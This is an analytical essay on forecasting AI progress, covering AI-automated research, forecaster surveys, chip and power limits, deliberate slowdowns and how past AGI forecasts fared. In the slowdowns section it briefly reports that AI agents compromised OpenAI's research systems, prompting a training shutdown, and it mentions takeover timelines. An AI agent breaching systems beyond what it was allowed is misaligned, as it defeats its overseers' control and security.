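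AI's research judgment, which may be the hardest part to automate, also shows some signs of improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This fits poorly with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents gave up on promising ideas too soon, although choosing one next step is easier than managing a project for six days.

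Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, because in both fields a persistent researcher can find many easy improvements. The comparison is weakest where testing is expensive. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but nobody can be sure that a new training method works at full scale without a large training run. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last.

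### Where forecasters part company

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey in which they asked 8 specialists in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two years before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists gave this a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%. METR and the institute also tried to find out why the two groups disagreed.

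The organisers then asked how various test results would change people's answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the specialists' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so that result would remove most of their disagreement about acceleration. A result on day-long research tasks would hardly change their answers, because many of them already expected AI to beat people at those by 2027.

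The specialists' median barely moved, which is surprising if completing month-long projects is strong evidence. They may have already expected AI to manage such projects, or doubted that completing them would be enough. When the organisers instead asked them to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

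The groups disagreed far more about what would happen next. They considered four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median estimate was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean general AI. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

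The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger study. Only one of the eight specialists had a doctorate in computer science. Still, the survey identified a useful test that AI hasn't clearly passed. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents just six days for each project, and the reviewers rejected both papers.

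Someone can also expect AI development to become fully automated without expecting an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Whether that successor would take less time to build than its predecessor depends on how hard the next improvements are and how many chips the AI has.

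### Chips, electricity and money

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Slower growth would leave less computing power for training runs and experiments. It might also make research less useful, because many past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. An AI that discovered excellent new methods might therefore have to wait for more chips before those methods helped.

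Electricity supply may force the growth of computing power to slow. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024 (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Capacity would grow 2.6-fold in those six years, while doubling every seven months would multiply computing power by more than a thousand. More efficient chips and a larger share of capacity for AI would together have to provide the remaining increase of nearly 500-fold, which seems far out of reach. If the experts are right about capacity, the growth of computing power has to slow sharply before 2030.

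Local opposition also limits data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s finding that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years.

Money can speed up AI development or slow it. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. But AI companies largely fund their expansion with investors' money, so a loss of confidence could slow them even while their models were improving. The size of the economy also limits spending. An industry that spent $100 billion a year and tripled its spending annually would need more than the whole world's output within seven years. Long before then, AI would have to make the economy much larger, or spending would have to grow more slowly.

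### Deliberate slowdowns

The 2026 pauses show that companies can slow down parts of their own research, but the effect can be limited. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. It then did much less reinforcement learning, and for two weeks did none on the models it was preparing to release.

A narrower restriction in August had much less effect. OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments, and in the following week the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so most of the computing power had moved to other research. If that research improved the next model, the restriction delayed the loop by much less than the drop in work on Astra suggests.

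An industry-wide slowdown would require competitors to agree. A statement that Clark published in full warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of all frontier AI development. In September, Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while Altman and Huang argued that companies would keep AI development at a safe pace on their own. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

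The think tank IFP proposes that governments set thresholds in advance, based on which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing applications or making automated research safer. The plan accounts for the fact that companies will find other uses for idle chips, but it relies on outsiders being able to see how those chips are used.

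### What forecasts assume about slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's latest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Extrapolations of METR's time horizons implicitly assume the same, because they extend a trend from years with few deliberate pauses. The AI Impacts question about every task also asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Metaculus and LEAP, by contrast, ask what will actually happen, so their forecasters should already have allowed for pauses, regulation and war.

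A possible slowdown can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 if nobody slows down, and that the chance of one by mid-2026 was practically zero. Someone who accepts the model but thinks there is a 50% chance of a two-year delay should give 25% for mid-2028. A Metaculus forecaster could therefore give a later date than Kokotajlo while agreeing with him entirely about the technology.

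Slowdowns also differ in what they delay. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Release delays therefore push back forecasts such as Metaculus's, which require a public announcement, but have little effect on when a company first automates its own coding. A halt to training would delay both.

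## How earlier forecasts have turned out

No forecast of general AI has clearly come true yet, so it is hard to know whose dates to trust. The available evidence comes from predicted dates for human-level AI that have passed, and from forecasts of narrower things, such as test scores and revenue, that people can check within a few years.

### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. Two researchers had searched the literature back to the 1950s for predictions about AI, and 95 of the 257 they found included a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range and the median when several experts gave dates. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged, so the dataset mixes dates for intermediate AI, general AI and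 superintelligence.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, the most common range. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to be disproved during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

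Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those predictions clustered about as many years ahead as the rest. This is only limited evidence against the forecasters, because only fairly short predictions could have failed by 2012. If someone said in 1965 that AI was a century away, that date won't pass until 2065. A prediction that people repeat for decades can also eventually be right. Sixteen to 25 years from 2012 is 2028 to 2037, which includes the latest dates from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.

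The study is best known for claiming that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That claim comes from a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they had used to identify experts actually showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. As a result, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's background:

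| Predictor | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. Published predictions probably have a similar bias, since people who don't expect AI soon have less reason to write about it. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those he surveyed apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. But the dataset seems to include his whole survey as one prediction.

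Independently of the spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people get better at judging something when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters of general AI may wait decades to find out. The date of general AI is especially hard to predict if it needs a new idea, such as a new way for models to learn on the job, rather than only more work. Managers can usually estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

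Casual guesses are weaker evidence still. Speakers at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague named dates "almost entirely for fun", according to Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*. Ryota Kanai said 2030, Tomas Mikolov said 50 years, and Kenneth Stanley said between 20 and 2,000 years. Ben Goertzel, the head of the AI company SingularityNET, chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday. That date was a joke and should not be scored, but he also said more seriously that human-level AI was less than ten years away, which means by 2028.

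### Forecasts of specific abilities

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a much better record. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting dangers to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. They made their last updates on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

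| AI's result on | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (gold standard in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

One unlikely result would prove little, but both groups thought all four were unlikely. The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

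The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress, not because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress in green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

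Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the 3rd percentile in the tournament. But individually they didn't beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend.

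LEAP's experts underestimated AI again in late 2025, when they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, but a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and two of them had solved the same one.

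LEAP's spring 2026 forecast of time horizons also looks too low. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected an 80% horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of the year. In November, METR put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, Astra's 80% horizon is already roughly seven hours.

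In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median forecasts were about 2022 for AI to fold laundry as fast as shop staff, 2026 to write good high-school history essays, and 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Robots were still too slow at laundry in 2022, but language models could write the essays by 2023. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, well above the best human score. Researchers gave each date as the year by which they thought success was 50% likely, so we should expect some tasks to be achieved early and others late, but the 25-year error on the Putnam is very large.

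A more optimistic group did better in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media posts, made predictions for the end of that year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
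| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people had an easier task than the tournament's forecasters because they were predicting only a year ahead. Many also knew that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before o3 were too low on that test, and later ones were slightly too high. The group was most overconfident about revenue. People could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

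### Forecasts that ran too fast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot because the possibility that AI will take many decades makes a forecaster's median later without changing the most likely year.

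In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged across categories instead.

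By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it used 75% to adjust its forecasts. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so this estimate isn't fully comparable with the earlier one. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. At 60%, it would happen in March 2028.

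That arithmetic assumes the pace stays the same. The early part of the scenario mostly extends existing trends in revenue, chips and coding. Its most disputed prediction is that AI will then speed up AI research enormously, and the accuracy of the early part is weak evidence for that. Some of its other predictions have already turned out wrong. China doesn't appear to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American companies are not secure against current AI agents.

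Company leaders' predictions have missed by more. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judges Musk's prediction mostly false and Amodei's false in any sense that matters. Amodei's prediction came closer to the truth at his own company, which reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its code.

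Other predictions will soon reach their deadlines. Musk also said that superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, if not, in 2026 "for sure". Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned that into a testable prediction and gave it about a 6% chance.

Some predictions are harder to grade. In 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser said that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. But even the stronger Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of only about three hours. Schrittwieser was therefore right only if succeeding half the time is enough, and a customer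 may need more reliable work.

Taylor notes that striking short-term predictions tend to come from people who expect AI to impress them. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain more optimists, even if sceptics are wrong just as often. She includes one of her own mistakes, a 2023 prediction that in 2025 AI would probably still fail at certain word puzzles that people find easy. But Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

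### How forecasters have changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published an unusually full history of their median dates for AGI. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures are derived from the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
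| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Some of the early figures are approximate. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018, so the project inferred one from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which might come before or after AGI.

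Both men moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025. Lifland attributes part of his change to corrections to the group's model, and part to a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In 2026, faster progress in coding led both men to move their dates earlier. The number of years each man expected until AGI changed over time, although the cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's data might lead one to expect it to stay fixed. Lifland put AGI 39 years away in 2021, six in April 2025, nine in January 2026 and seven in April 2026.

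Other forecasters changed their dates in the same directions. In one informal collection of repeated forecasts, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved to later dates during 2025, as Metaculus did, and only Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. If forecasters promptly took in all the available evidence, nobody could predict which way they would move next. These shared swings therefore suggest that many people react late to the same news.

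After METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, people revised their forecasts again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks they should have done so months earlier, but he also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. By his account, Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

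Jack Clark has also moved his most likely date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). One reason was a result on TasteVal, which tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. But the test has only eight tasks and doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of what human researchers still do.

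### From test scores to dates for general AI

If experts underestimated AI's test scores, their dates for general AI may also be too late, depending on their reasons for those dates. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected AI to master the hardest tests in 10 years and become general 20 years after that, in 2052. AI then masters the tests in three years. If the person still has good reasons to expect the second step to take 20 years, the new date is 2045. But if the second step also takes three-tenths of the expected time, it takes six years and the date is 2031.

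Some evidence supports treating the two steps separately. Half of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but they forecast test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect rapid gains on tests but still think general AI is decades away if they consider tests a poor guide to it. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy in the tournament and their views on long-term risks.

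Revenue is the best evidence that the mistake goes beyond tests, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even an optimistic group had expected. But companies will pay for a tool that their staff have to supervise, so high revenue is compatible with a long intermediate stage. Naam thinks *AI 2027*, like METR's trend, greatly overestimates the length of task that AI can complete in real research.

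LEAP's experts who chose 2050 because they expected slow progress in programming should therefore choose an earlier date, but those who chose it because AI can't yet learn a job from experience have much less reason to do so. Survey designers could distinguish these groups by asking people which abilities they think will arrive last, and when.

The best way so far to forecast test scores a year or two ahead is to extend the trend and compare it with the median of many forecasters. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting general AI. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
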